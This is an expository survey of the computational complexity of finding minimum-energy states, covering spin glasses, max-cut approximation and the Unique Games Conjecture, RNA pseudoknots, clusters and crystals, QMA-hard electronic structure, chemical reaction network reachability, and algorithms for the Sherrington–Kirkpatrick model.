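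In *On the computational complexity of Ising spin glass models* (1982), Francisco Barahona proved that finding a ground state is NP-hard in three dimensions, and also in two dimensions with a magnetic field. Without a field, polynomial-time algorithms can find a ground state on finite two-dimensional lattices. According to *Verifying the output of quantum optimizers with ground-state energy lower bounds* (2018), two stacked square layers are enough to make the problem NP-hard, even if every coupling is −1, 0 or 1.

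A design like a printed circuit board shows why a second layer matters. It starts with a maximum-cut problem in which all weights are 1 and no node has more than three links. The problem is still NP-hard under these restrictions. The nodes go along one edge of the upper layer. Each link becomes a path of $k$ bonds, all aligning except one, and every unused coupling is zero. If the spins at the ends of a path differ, all its bonds can be satisfied and its lowest energy is $-k$. If they are equal, at least one bond must be unsatisfied, so its lowest energy is $-k+2$. A path of any length therefore has the same effect as a single opposing bond.

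The upper layer carries the paths away from the nodes and the lower layer carries them sideways, so they can cross without touching. A network of $n$ nodes takes about $9n^2$ grid points, or 90,000 for a hundred nodes, far fewer than the $4\times10^{81}$ beads that the HP-model proof needed for ten nodes. However, the couplings in a real alloy are scattered at random and would almost never form paths like these.

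In a single layer, the paths would have to cross at a shared spin. If some pattern of couplings let them cross there without affecting each other, the matching algorithm would solve every maximum-cut problem in polynomial time, so P would equal NP.

With a magnetic field, finding the ground state is NP-hard even for a single layer of spins. The proof uses the independent-set problem, which is to find the largest set of nodes in a network with no two of them linked. This problem is NP-hard even for networks that have exactly three links at every node and can be drawn on a flat surface without any links crossing. In the corresponding spin glass, each node has a spin and each link is an opposing bond of strength 1. The field lowers the energy by 1 for each up spin and raises it by 1 for each down spin.

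With $n$ spins and $m$ bonds, the state with every spin up has energy $m-n$. Turning one spin down satisfies three bonds, which lowers the energy by 6, but costs 2 because the spin now points against the field. If two of the down spins are linked, the bond between them is unsatisfied again, which costs 4 more than if each had been turned down separately. For a set $D$ of down spins, the energy is therefore

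$$H=m-n-4|D|+4\,(\text{number of bonds within }D).$$

If a bond joins two spins in $D$, turning one of them back up does not raise the energy, because having one fewer spin in $D$ adds 4 and having fewer bonds within $D$ subtracts at least 4. Some ground state therefore has no bonds within $D$, and its energy is $m-n-4\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the size of the largest independent set. A fast algorithm for finding the ground-state energy would therefore solve the independent-set problem quickly too.

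A uniform field has the same effect as one extra spin with an equal bond to every other spin. On a large flat lattice, those bonds cannot all be drawn without crossings, so adding a field is much like adding a second layer.

### Crossings, dimensions and three-spin interactions

A network is planar if it can be drawn on paper without any links crossing. *Spin-glass dynamics* (2024) notes that a two-dimensional magnet need not be planar; for example, one made of two stacked layers is not. Sorin Istrail, who also worked on the protein proofs, showed in 2000 that the difficulty for repeating lattices depends on whether they are planar. Finding the ground state is NP-hard for every non-planar crystal lattice if the couplings can be chosen freely. One such lattice is a flat square lattice with bonds along both diagonals of each square.

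This result does not extend to every network that has crossings. Joining the opposite edges of a square lattice to make a doughnut shape makes it nonplanar, but polynomial-time methods can still find its ground state when the couplings are whole numbers of limited size. The bonds in this lattice wrap around in only two directions, whereas Istrail's lattices have crossings throughout.

The boundary between easy and hard problems does not match a change in physical behaviour either. Simulations indicate that a three-dimensional spin glass has a freezing transition above absolute zero and a flat one does not. Two stacked flat layers should also have none, because on large scales they behave like a two-dimensional magnet, yet finding their ground state is still NP-hard.

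Finding the ground state of a planar spin glass can still be hard if interactions involve more than two spins. In *Optimizing glassy p-spin models*, Thomas and Katzgraber (2010) studied spins on a flat lattice of triangles, where each triangle contributes $-J_{ijk}s_is_js_k$ to the energy. They showed how to translate any three-dimensional spin glass with two-spin interactions into this model.

Any state of the three-dimensional magnet can be described by the closed surfaces that separate spins flipped relative to a reference state from unflipped ones. Thomas and Katzgraber represent these surfaces as a wire frame and flatten it onto the triangles. The wires become boundaries between regions of spins, and huge couplings prevent boundaries from appearing anywhere else. The flattened frame needs three kinds of junction, which suitable couplings on the triangles can produce. At the first, wires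 cross without affecting each other. At the second, a state must use all four wires or none. At the third, it can use any even number of wires. A magnet of $N$ spins becomes a flat one with at most about $N^4$ spins, so the translation takes polynomial time. Because the translation needs specially chosen couplings, many of them zero, it proves hardness for some distributions of couplings but not all.

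### Getting the energy nearly right

All these proofs concern the exact minimum energy. On a lattice, the ground state's energy per spin is much easier to estimate. For $N$ spins on a cubic lattice with couplings of strength at most $J$, one can divide the lattice into boxes with $L$ spins along each side, find each box's ground state while ignoring the bonds between boxes, and combine the results.

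A box has $L^2$ spins on each of its six faces, and two boxes share each bond that passes between them. The number of ignored bonds, $M$, is therefore at most $3L^2$ per box, or $3N/L$ in all. Let $E_0$ be the true minimum energy. In the true ground state, the ignored bonds can account for no less than $-JM$ of the energy, so the energy inside the boxes is at most $E_0+JM$. The separate box minima add up to no more than this. Putting the ignored bonds back adds at most another $JM$, so the assembled state has energy $E$ with

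$$E-E_0\;\le\;2JM\;\le\;\frac{6JN}{L}.$$

The error is at most $6J/L$ per spin, and a small refinement halves it. Flipping every spin in a box leaves the energy inside the box unchanged, so one can add the boxes one at a time and flip each whenever that lowers the energy of its bonds with earlier boxes. Restoring the ignored bonds then doesn't raise the total energy.

A computer can solve each box one layer at a time. For every pattern of the current layer, it stores the lowest energy the box could have up to that point, then does the same for the next layer. This takes $2^{O(L^2)}$ steps, so the exponent grows like the area of a layer, not the volume of the box. If $L=4$, each layer has 65,536 patterns, while the whole box has about $1.8\times10^{19}$ states.

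For any fixed accuracy, $L$ is fixed and the total time grows only in proportion to $N$, so the energy per spin is easy to approximate in the complexity-theory sense. But the guarantee has little practical value. Even with the refinement, guaranteeing an error below $0.1J$ per spin requires boxes more than 30 spins on a side, and each layer of such a box has more than $2^{900}$ patterns. The actual error may be much smaller than the bound, but this argument doesn't prove that. The same layer-by-layer method also finds the exact ground state if the whole lattice is treated as one box. This takes $2^{O(N^{2/3})}$ steps, which is less than exponential in $N$ even though the problem is NP-hard.

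Finding the exact ground state of a planar network of spins in a magnetic field is NP-hard, but *Classical approximation schemes for the ground-state energy* (2007), by Nikhil Bansal, Sergey Bravyi and Barbara Terhal, gives a fast way to approximate the ground-state energy. The method also covers a class of quantum magnets.

A state with nearly the right energy can still have the wrong spins. In a cubic lattice of 100 × 100 × 100 spins, flipping every spin in one half of the ground state changes the energy of only the 10,000 bonds where the halves meet. The energy rises by at most $20{,}000J$, or $0.02J$ per spin, yet half a million spins now point the wrong way relative to the rest. The box method can make this kind of mistake at every boundary. It can also get the pattern inside a box wrong, because a different pattern might have lower energy once the bonds to neighbouring boxes are included.

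*Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (Buhai, Ghoshal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that almost all cuts are nearly optimal in the extreme case of a large network where every node is linked to every other. If a state of the corresponding magnet has nearly the lowest energy, you can therefore infer almost nothing about which spins are up. The approximation algorithms for the HP model have a similar limitation.

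### Networks that don't divide into boxes

The box argument works because a large box has far fewer bonds on its surface than inside it. Networks with links between distant or randomly chosen nodes may have no such boxes, and dividing them into small pieces can mean ignoring a large fraction of the links. Even a rough estimate of the energy can be hard to compute for these networks.

Choosing each node's side by coin toss cuts half the links on average. In 1995 Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time algorithm whose cuts have, on average, at least 0.878 of the maximum weight. It first replaces each spin with an arrow of length one that can point in any direction in a space with as many dimensions as there are spins. A link whose arrows are at an angle $\theta$ scores $(1-\cos\theta)/2$ times its weight, so opposite arrows score the full weight and parallel ones score nothing.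 Semidefinite programming can find arrows with essentially the highest total score in polynomial time.

The algorithm then slices the space in two at random through the arrows' common starting point, and groups the spins by which side their arrows are on. The slice separates two arrows at an angle $\theta$ with probability $\theta/\pi$. On average, a link therefore keeps at least about 0.878 of its score, $(1-\cos\theta)/2$, with the lowest fraction at about 134°. For a triangle of equal opposing bonds, the best arrows are 120° apart and score 2.25 in total. Every slice through these arrows cuts exactly two links, the most that any cut of a triangle can have. For a mixture of aligning and opposing bonds, the algorithm also guarantees 0.878 of the greatest possible weight of satisfied bonds.

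As of August 2026, researchers had proved Max-Cut NP-hard to approximate only for ratios above 16/17, or about 0.941, according to *Max-Cut without the Unique Games crutch*. *Optimal inapproximability results for MAX-CUT and other 2-variable CSPs*, by Subhash Khot, Guy Kindler, Elchanan Mossel and Ryan O'Donnell, showed that 0.878 is the limit for fast algorithms if a conjecture Khot made in 2002 is true.

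That conjecture is about "unique games". In a unique game, each variable has $k$ possible values. Each constraint involves two variables, and for each value of one, exactly one value of the other satisfies the constraint. A spin glass with bonds of equal strength is a unique game with $k=2$. If all the constraints can be satisfied together, it is easy to do so by choosing a value for one variable and following the constraints from there, as in a magnet without frustration. According to the Unique Games Conjecture, the problem becomes hard if even a few constraints must fail. More precisely, for any small positive $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, there is a $k$ for which it is NP-hard to distinguish games where some assignment satisfies at least a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the constraints from games where none satisfies more than a fraction $\delta$.

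OpenAI released a proof of the unique games conjecture on 6 October 2026 in *The Unique Games Theorem*. Its abstract, in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) on Lance Fortnow's website, describes a polynomial-time reduction from 3-SAT to unique games. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, notes that the proof has a certificate in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A second manuscript in the collection, *A Direct Proof of Optimal Max-Cut Hardness*, proves without relying on the conjecture that guaranteeing any fixed ratio above the Goemans–Williamson value for maximum cut is NP-hard, even if all links have equal weight.

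In the hardest cases for the algorithm, it is NP-hard to distinguish networks whose best cut contains about 84.5% of the links from networks whose best cut contains about 74.2%. If every link is an opposing bond of strength $J$, the corresponding ground-state energies are about $-0.69J$ and $-0.48J$ per bond. So unless P = NP, no fast algorithm can estimate the ground-state energy per bond to within $0.1J$ on every network. On a cubic lattice, the box method can estimate it to any chosen accuracy in time proportional to the number of spins.

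Guaranteeing 0.878 of the maximum number of satisfied bonds is also weaker than guaranteeing 0.878 of the ground-state energy. If the best state satisfies 75% of equal bonds, its energy is $-0.5J$ per bond. A state with 0.878 times as many satisfied bonds has an energy of only about $-0.32J$ per bond, less than two thirds of the ground-state energy in magnitude. No such constant-factor guarantee is achievable for unsatisfied bonds, however, unless P = NP. The *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a proof that, for networks in which every bond is opposing, it is NP-hard to come within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible number of them. On a flat lattice without a field, a matching algorithm finds this minimum exactly.

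Limiting the number of bonds per spin makes little difference to these results. Buhai and colleagues proved that if no spin has more than $d$ bonds, a fast algorithm can beat 0.878 by an amount roughly proportional to $1/d$. They also proved that for large $d$ no fast algorithm can do much better, assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast randomised algorithms. Lattices are easier to approximate because a spin's neighbours are also close to one another, so large boxes have relatively few bonds on their surfaces. Even without this geometry, fast algorithms can typically get much closer to the minimum than these worst-case limits in infinite-range models, where every pair of spins has its own random coupling.

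## Hardness proofs for RNA, crystals, electrons and reaction networks

Finding a spin glass's ground state is easy on a flat lattice and generally becomes hard once bonds can cross. Crossings also matter in RNA folding, but they alone don't make the problem hard.

### RNA with and without crossing pairs

RNA is a chain of four kinds of unit, the bases A, C, G and U. It folds mainly by pairing G with C, A with U and, more weakly, G with U. These pairs make up the molecule's secondary structure. Two pairs cross if exactly one base of one pair lies between the two bases of the other along the chain.

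Suppose that no pairs may cross and the aim is to form as many as possible. Let $M(i,j)$ be the largest number of pairs in the stretch from base $i$ to base $j$. Then

$$M(i,j)=\max\Big\{M(i+1,j),\ \max_{k}\big[1+M(i+1,k-1)+M(k+1,j)\big]\Big\},$$

where $k$ runs over the bases from $i+4$ to $j$ that can pair with base $i$. The chain cannot bend sharply enough to pair bases closer than that, so $M=0$ for any stretch of fewer than five bases. The first option leaves base $i$ unpaired. The second pairs it with base $k$, and since no pair may cross this one, the bases between $i$ and $k$ can be solved separately from those after $k$.

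A computer fills in a table of $M$ from the shortest stretches to the longest, a method called dynamic programming. For the sequence GGGAAAUCC, the middle stretch AAA has no pairs. Adding the bases on either side gives GAAAU, with one pair, then GGAAAUC with two and the whole chain with three. A chain of $N$ bases has about $N^2/2$ stretches, each with up to $N$ choices of $k$, for a total of about $N^3/6$ steps. A chain of 3,000 bases takes about 4.5 billion steps, or a few seconds on an ordinary computer. More realistic energy rules, which favour pairs stacked directly on one another and penalise loops, need extra tables, but the same method works.

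The recurrence fails for structures with crossing pairs, called pseudoknots, because the best pairing inside a stretch can depend on the pairing outside it. If each pair contributes a fixed energy regardless of the others, the best structure is still a maximum-weight matching, since each base has at most one partner. Edmonds's algorithm finds this matching in polynomial time, as it does for frustrated squares. The problem becomes NP-hard when arbitrary crossings are allowed and a pair's energy depends on its neighbours. Rune Lyngsø and Christian Pedersen proved this in 2000, as did Tatsuya Akutsu.

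Pseudoknots are a small part of known RNA structures but often have a function, according to *TT2NE* (2010), which presents an algorithm for predicting them. In some viruses, for example, a pseudoknot makes the cell's protein-building machinery slip by one base as it reads the RNA. The algorithm of Rivas and Eddy, in *A dynamic programming algorithm for RNA structure prediction including pseudoknots*, finds minimum-energy structures with pseudoknots for an RNA of $N$ bases in at most about $N^6$ steps, using about $N^4$ units of storage. Because it runs in polynomial time, it can't cover every possible pseudoknot unless P = NP, but an algorithm only needs to cover the kinds that occur in nature. The running time is a more immediate problem, since at a billion steps a second, $N^6$ steps take 17 minutes for 100 bases and 32 years for 1,000.

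### Clusters and crystals

An atomic cluster is a group of three to several hundred atoms. Many papers describe finding its lowest-energy shape as NP-hard and cite a 1985 proof by Wille and Vennik. Their version of the problem is to choose $N$ sites from a list so as to minimise the total energy of all pairs of chosen sites. They encoded the travelling salesman problem by giving each pair of sites its own energy.

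Adib, in *NP-hardness of the cluster minimization problem revisited*, objected that the earlier proof doesn't apply to real clusters, in which the energy of two identical atoms depends only on the distance between them. Adib's new proof meets this condition. It starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether $N$ discs with no overlaps can be chosen from a set of equal discs on a table. The centre of each disc becomes a possible site for an atom. Two atoms have energy 2 if their discs overlap and 1 if they do not, so $N$ atoms can have a total energy of $N(N-1)/2$ only if none of the chosen discs overlap.

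This proof requires a force that changes abruptly at one distance and sites that can be placed anywhere. Adib noted that computer studies normally use a regular cubic grid, where the same disc problem has a fast algorithm, and left that case open.

Crystals have a similar history. Crystal structure prediction starts from a chemical formula and looks for the repeating arrangement of ions with the lowest energy. Adamson, Deligkas and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Energy Minimisation for Crystal Structure Prediction*, found papers calling this NP-hard merely because the number of arrangements is exponential, which proves nothing. They supplied proofs for a related problem: given an overcrowded arrangement of ions, decide which to remove, keeping the total charge zero, so that the rest have the lowest energy. The energy of two ions with charges $q_i$ and $q_j$ at distance $r$ is

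$$U=Ae^{-Br}-\frac{C}{r^6}+\frac{q_iq_j}{r},$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the types of ion. The removal problem is NP-hard even with just two types of ion, of charge +1 and −1, but the proof chooses the short-range parameters as part of the instance. In a real material, chemistry fixes them. Adamson and colleagues also proved hardness for the electric term $q_iq_j/r$ alone, but this time the charges can be arbitrarily large. That proof encodes the knapsack problem, which, like the partition problem that Ngo and Marks used for carbon chains, is hard only when the numbers are enormous. Real ions have charges of a few units.

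None of these results covers the full problem of predicting a crystal's structure from its chemical formula. *Crystal Structure Prediction via Oblivious Local Search* (2020) listed several versions of this problem and reported that none had a correct hardness proof. A later result covers periodic arrangements on a grid, but again the parameters of the force are part of the input.

Navarro and Emmerich (2026), in *Computational Complexity and Energy Landscapes of Coulomb Crystals*, proved hardness without invented forces. Their ions are identical and repel each other by the ordinary electric force, and only the list of permitted sites varies. The proof uses tiny squares of four sites, each with two ions on one diagonal, and the choice of diagonal acts as a spin. Both choices have the same total charge and the same centre, so the interaction between two spins falls off as the fifth power of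 distance, much faster than the repulsion between ions. Neighbouring squares in a row or column have lower energy when their ions lie on the same diagonal, like spins with an aligning bond, while squares at 45 degrees to each other have lower energy with opposite diagonals. Navarro and Emmerich used these squares to reproduce the independent-set problem that is also used to prove hardness for flat spin glasses in a magnetic field. The squares are far smaller than any ion trap could make them.

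The situation is different if the ions can move freely in a fixed trap. Instances then differ only in the number of ions and the energy threshold in the question, and each number of ions has just one minimum energy. A table of these energies, accurate enough to answer questions up to a given length quickly, would be of polynomial size. If the problem were NP-hard, similar tables would exist for every problem in NP. Most theorists think that very unlikely, since it would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of ever larger complexity classes built on NP. The same argument applies to equal charges on a sphere, which Wolfram, in *[NP completeness in] natural systems*, listed among the NP-complete problems.

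But nobody has a fast way to compute the table. Navarro and Emmerich simulated up to 100 ions in a flat trap. As the number of ions grew, the chance that a search from a random start would reach the best known energy fell from nearly 100% to about 1%, and the expected search time grew about tenfold for every 50 ions. Finding a minimum can therefore be difficult in practice even when it is probably not NP-hard.

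### Electrons and QMA

Crystal and protein models treat atoms as objects with definite positions, but the electrons that hold a molecule together obey quantum mechanics. Describing a quantum state of $n$ two-state particles can take $2^n$ numbers, so no one could write out a general state of a hundred particles. This makes it difficult even to check a proposed ground state.

QMA is the quantum counterpart of NP. Instead of a written solution, the checker receives a quantum state of polynomially many qubits, the two-state units of a quantum computer, and tests it on a quantum computer in polynomial time. A problem is in QMA if there is a test that some state passes with probability at least 2/3 when the answer is yes, and that no state passes with probability above 1/3 when the answer is no. Alexei Kitaev proved that estimating the ground-state energy of a general system of qubits is QMA-complete,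 even if each interaction involves only a few qubits. Quantum computers probably can't solve QMA-complete problems efficiently, just as ordinary computers probably can't solve NP-complete problems efficiently.

For chemistry, the relevant energy is that of electrons in an electric field:

$$H=-\frac12\sum_i\nabla_i^2+\sum_iV(\mathbf r_i)+\frac12\sum_{i\neq j}\frac1{|\mathbf r_i-\mathbf r_j|}.$$

The terms are the electrons' kinetic energy, their energy in the external field $V$ and the repulsion between them. In a molecule, $V$ comes from the attraction of the nuclei. Only this term differs between molecules with the same number of electrons, which makes it difficult to encode a hard problem. In 2009, Norbert Schuch and Frank Verstraete overcame this difficulty by adding a magnetic field that varies from place to place, and proved that the resulting problem is QMA-hard.

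O'Gorman, Irani and colleagues (2021) proved hardness without the magnetic field in *Electronic Structure in a Fixed Basis is QMA-complete*. Chemists approximate the electrons' state using a finite list of orbitals, functions that describe where an electron might be. O'Gorman and colleagues encoded the hard problem in the choice of orbitals. Strong repulsion keeps two electrons from sharing an orbital, so each orbital holds one electron, whose spin serves as a qubit. Because electrons can hop between orbitals, pairs of spins favour opposite directions, and the orbitals determine how strongly. Earlier work had shown that finding the ground-state energy of such a quantum magnet is QMA-hard.

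They also showed that the problem is NP-complete when the electrons are restricted to the simple kind of state used in the Hartree–Fock method, a standard approximation in chemistry. However, their construction is very unlike a molecule, because it sets $V=0$, so there are no nuclei and only the list of orbitals holds the electrons in place. They left open whether the problem is still hard when the orbitals approximate the true state well, or when the field comes only from nuclei at fixed positions.

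The evidence from actual molecules is more encouraging. In *Is there evidence for exponential quantum advantage in quantum chemistry?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022) found little evidence that typical molecules require exponential time on ordinary computers but only polynomial time on quantum computers.

The usual quantum algorithm needs a starting state that resembles the ground state. Lee and colleagues tested simple starting states on clusters of iron and sulphur like those in many enzymes. Their overlap with the ground state fell exponentially as the number of metal atoms grew. For the eight-metal cluster where a bacterial enzyme, nitrogenase, converts nitrogen from the air, the overlap was about $10^{-7}$, so the algorithm would have to run about ten million times. A better starting state would help, but an ordinary computer that could find one might also be able to calculate the energy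 directly.

On ordinary computers, one standard method took time roughly proportional to chain length for alkanes, which are simple chains of carbon and hydrogen, and its error per carbon atom stayed constant. But alkanes are among the easiest molecules, and materials with strongly interacting electrons are still difficult. The iron–sulphur results alone are also compatible with those clusters being hard for both kinds of computer. However, the largest iron–sulphur clusters in nature have eight metal atoms, which limits how far difficulty can grow with cluster size in living things, even if the growth is exponential.

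### What a chemical mixture can become

For a mixture of chemicals, the problem is to determine what a given set of molecules can turn into through a list of possible reactions, rather than to find a minimum. In a chemical reaction network, a state is the number of molecules of each kind, and a reaction can occur whenever enough of its ingredients are present. *Computing with Chemical Reaction Networks* (Brijder, 2018) gives an example with the reactions 3A → 2B, B + C → A, C → B and B → C. One A and two Cs can become A + B + C and then 2A, where no further reaction is possible.

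The reachability problem is to decide whether a network can get from one given state to another. Computer scientists study it in an equivalent form, reachability in vector addition systems. It is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always gives the right answer eventually. In *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Primitive-Recursive in Fixed Dimension* (2019), Jérôme Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz put an upper limit on the time needed. Czerwiński and Orlikowski proved a matching lower limit in *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021), and Leroux proved it independently.

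The time grows like the Ackermann function, which is built from a series of ever faster-growing functions. The first is $F_1(n)=2n$, and each later one, $F_k(n)$, starts from 1 and applies $F_{k-1}$ $n$ times. So $F_2(n)=2^n$, and $F_3(n)$ is a tower of $n$ twos, each the exponent of the one below. The Ackermann function is $F_n(n)$, which is 16 at $n=3$ and a tower of 65,536 twos at $n=4$. Unlike most hardness results for energy minimisation, this result holds even if P = NP. If the number of counters is fixed at $d$, the problem is no harder than level $F_d$, but *Improving Reachability in Vector Addition Systems through Pumpability* (2026) notes that the best known lower limit is only at about level $d/2$.

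The proof relies on networks that build up huge numbers of molecules. Suppose a mixture starts with one X, and each round turns every X into a Y and then every Y into two Xs. After $n$ rounds it has $2^n$ Xs. But a reaction can't require a molecule to be absent, only present, so one stage can begin before the previous one finishes. Czerwiński and Orlikowski add molecules whose numbers serve as a tally, and choose a target state that the network can reach only if every stage finished. Repeating this technique in layers gives the faster-growing functions.

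Reachability does not depend on how likely a reaction is. *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks* (Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues, 2008) let reactions occur at random at realistic rates and showed that a fixed set of reactions could run any computer program. A single molecule $S_i$ marks the current line of the program, and the number of M molecules stores a value. The reaction $S_i\to S_j+M$ adds one to the value, and $S_i+M\to S_j$ subtracts one. A third reaction, $S_i\to S_k$, jumps to another line when no M is left.

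The jump can also happen by mistake while some M remains. If subtraction is 99 times as fast as the jump, the chance of a mistake is 1% per step, so over 100 steps at least one mistake is more likely than not. To make mistakes rarer, the jump is allowed only when a "clock" molecule is present, and clock molecules become rarer as the number $A$ of another kind of molecule increases. Every successful subtraction increases $A$ by one, and the chance of a mistake is proportional to $1/A^2$. These chances add up to a finite total even over an endless computation, and starting with a larger $A$ makes the total as small as desired.

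No algorithm can determine, for every reaction network, whether it is likely to produce a particular molecule. Such an algorithm would solve the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can do this. An algorithm can, however, determine whether a network could possibly produce the molecule. Soloveichik and colleagues also showed that networks cannot run every program without some chance of error.

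These results depend on the number of molecules being unlimited. If no count could exceed $B$, a network with $d$ kinds of molecule would have at most $(B+1)^d$ states, and a computer could in principle search them all and calculate the probability of reaching each one. The very hard instances therefore need astronomically large counts. Storing $n$ bits in the count of one kind of molecule can also require up to $2^n$ molecules. For 100 bits, that many water molecules would weigh about 38 tonnes. In the bacterium *E. coli*, over 80% of genes have fewer than a hundred copies of their product per cell, according to *Programmability of Chemical Reaction Networks* by Cook, Soloveichik and colleagues, so the count of each such product can hold less than seven bits.

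A reaction such as X → 2X also creates matter from nothing. Doty and Zhu (2017), in *Computational Complexity of Atomic Chemical Reaction Networks*, treat it as shorthand for F + X → 2X, where F is a fuel that can run out. If every reaction conserves mass, the number of reachable states is at most exponential in the length of the network's description, and reachability can be decided in polynomial memory. For networks in which every molecule can break down into indivisible parts, Doty and Zhu proved that reachability is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem solvable in polynomial memory. PSPACE contains NP and is probably larger. But for a fixed list of reactions that conserve mass, the number of states grows only polynomially with the amount of material, so a computer can search them all in polynomial time.

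## How near the minimum fast algorithms get on random spin glasses

The hardness proofs for spin glasses rely on specially arranged couplings, which random ones almost never resemble, so an algorithm could fail on every instance that a reduction produces and still succeed on nearly every random one. For example, a hundred spins form 4,950 pairs. If a coin toss decides the sign of each pair's coupling, any particular pattern of signs has a chance of one in $2^{4950}$.

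Koehler and Shin (2025) point out in *Overlap Analysis of the Shortest Path Problem* that reductions rarely turn the natural random instances of one problem into those of another. Researchers therefore look for algorithms that succeed on almost all random instances, and try to prove that whole families of algorithms fail on them.

### The Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model

In 1975 David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick proposed a spin glass in which every pair of spins interacts. The energy formula is the usual one, and each coupling is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of spins. The variance shrinks as $N$ grows so that the total pull on each spin stays about the same size.

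Giorgio Parisi found a formula for the model's energy in 1979 by a non-rigorous method. Francesco Guerra and Michel Talagrand proved it in 2003 (Mourrat 2025, *Spin Glasses and the Parisi Formula*). The formula gives a ground-state energy of about −0.763168 per spin (Montanari 2026, *Spin Glass Concepts in Computer Science, Statistics, and Learning*). Almost every large sample has a ground-state energy very close to this value, so anyone can estimate it without looking at the couplings, but finding a state with that energy is difficult.

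For arbitrary couplings between all pairs, even a rough answer is out of reach. Mourrat notes that it is NP-hard to find a state with any fixed fraction of the ground-state energy, however small the fraction. (The 0.878 guarantee of Goemans and Williamson is for satisfied bonds, not for energy.)

Fast algorithms do far better on random couplings. Suppose we set the spins one at a time, pointing each in the direction the earlier ones pull it. The pull on the $k$th spin is a sum of $k-1$ random couplings, so its average size is about $0.798\sqrt{k/N}$, and setting the spin lowers the energy by that much. The average over all the spins is $0.798\times\tfrac23=0.532$, or 70% of the minimum.

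A better method first lets the spins be any real numbers whose squares add up to $N$. The leading eigenvector of the matrix of couplings then minimizes the energy, and a computer can find it quickly. Its energy is −1 per spin. Replacing each number with its sign raises the energy to $-2/\pi$ per spin, about −0.637, which is 83% of the minimum. Semidefinite programming, the method behind the 0.878 guarantee, does no better on this model.

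### Montanari's algorithm

*Optimization of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick Hamiltonian* (Montanari, 2018) gives an algorithm that closes the remaining gap to within any fixed $\varepsilon>0$. In at most $C(\varepsilon)N^2$ steps, it finds a state with at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the ground-state energy, with a probability that approaches 1 as $N$ grows. Just reading the couplings takes about $N^2/2$ steps. The proof assumes a property that most physicists believe the model has.

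That property concerns the overlap between two states,

$$q=\frac1N\sum_i s_is'_i,$$

which is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they agree on half their spins, as unrelated states do, and −1 if they are opposite. In the 1980s physicists worked out that the states close to the minimum are related like the leaves of a tree. Leaves on the same twig have a large overlap, while leaves that share only the trunk have an overlap near 0. Each branching point represents the average of all the states beyond it. At the root this average is close to zero for every spin, and it moves towards +1 or −1 on the way to the leaves, with each stretch of branch at right angles to the path before it.

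The algorithm follows one such path from the root to a leaf without having a map of the tree. It keeps a number $m_i$ for each spin, starting at 0, and repeats four steps:

1. Multiply the latest changes in the numbers by the couplings, to find how they pull on each spin.
2. Subtract the part of each pull that is only an echo of the spin's own earlier influence on the others.
3. Scale each result by a factor from Parisi's formula, which is smaller for spins that already lean strongly one way.
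4. Move each $m_i$ a short distance in the direction of its scaled pull.

Subtracting the echo keeps each move nearly at right angles to the earlier ones, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sum of the squares $m_i^2$ grows by about the same amount each time. When the sum gets close to $N$, nearly all the numbers are close to +1 or −1. The algorithm trims any outside the range from −1 to +1, then goes through the spins in order and sets each one to +1 or −1, whichever gives the lower energy with the others held fixed. This pass never raises the energy, because the energy is linear in each $m_i$ separately. A round takes about $N^2$ operations, and the number of rounds depends on the accuracy but not on $N$.

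The unproved assumption is that the tree branches at every level, so that near-optimal states exist at every overlap from 0 up to the largest possible. Precise numerical solutions of Parisi's formula support this, but Montanari's 2026 survey still describes it as a belief. The theorem gives no value for $C(\varepsilon)$, so it can't be used to work out how long reaching an error of 1% would take. *A CLuP algorithm to practically achieve ~0.76 SK-model ground state free energy* (2025) presents a method that reaches about −0.76 per spin.

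Montanari extended the theorem to other kinds of couplings, including those set by coin tosses, and to maximum cuts of dense random networks. In a network of 1,000 nodes with a 50% chance of a link between each pair, a random split cuts about 125,000 of the 250,000 links, and the best split cuts about 131,000. A guarantee of 0.878 of the maximum doesn't help here, because a random split already achieves 95% of it. Montanari's algorithm can approximate the extra 6,000 links as closely as desired.

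These algorithms do not find the ground state. If the tree branches all the way down to the root, two runs with different random starts can end in states that agree on little more than half their spins, even though both energies are within 1% of the minimum.

The algorithm also can't prove that no lower state exists. The eigenvector method can't find the exact minimum energy, but it guarantees that the energy is no lower than about −1 per spin. Afonso Bandeira, Dmitriy Kunisky and Alexander Wein found evidence that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a tighter limit, as Montanari's survey reports. They constructed random couplings whose ground state is near −1, and showed that a broad class of powerful algorithms cannot distinguish them from ordinary ones. Parisi's formula rules out an energy of −0.9 for almost all samples, but a computer probably can't quickly certify that a particular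 sample is not an exception.

### Near-optimal states on separate islands

Some random models have a tree with a long stretch where nothing branches. Their near-optimal states form small, widely separated clusters, so any two of these states differ in either very few spins or many. This is called the overlap gap property.

It occurs in many $p$-spin models, where every group of $p$ spins has its own random coupling. For $p=10$ a short calculation shows why. Scale the couplings so that the energy of any one state has variance $N$ over the random draws. The lowest of the $2^N$ energies is then close to $-1.177N$. Call a state near-optimal if it has at least 95% of this energy. The expected number of pairs of near-optimal states with overlap $q$ is roughly

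$$2^{\,N\left[\,1+h(q)-\frac{2(0.95)^2}{1+q^{10}}\right]}.$$

The 1 stands for the $2^N$ choices of the first state, and $h(q)$ for the $2^{Nh(q)}$ states that have overlap $q$ with it. The last term is the chance that both energies are low enough. It contains $q^{10}$ because that is the correlation between the two energies. (As $p$ grows, this correlation vanishes for all distinct overlaps, which gives the random energy model that physicists also use for proteins.)

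At $q=0.8$, $h(q)$ is 0.469 and the exponent is about $-0.161N$. With a thousand spins, the expected number of such pairs is around $10^{-48}$, so there are almost certainly none. The exponent is negative for overlaps between about 0.52 and 0.92, so two near-optimal states agree on either at least 96% of their spins or at most 76%.

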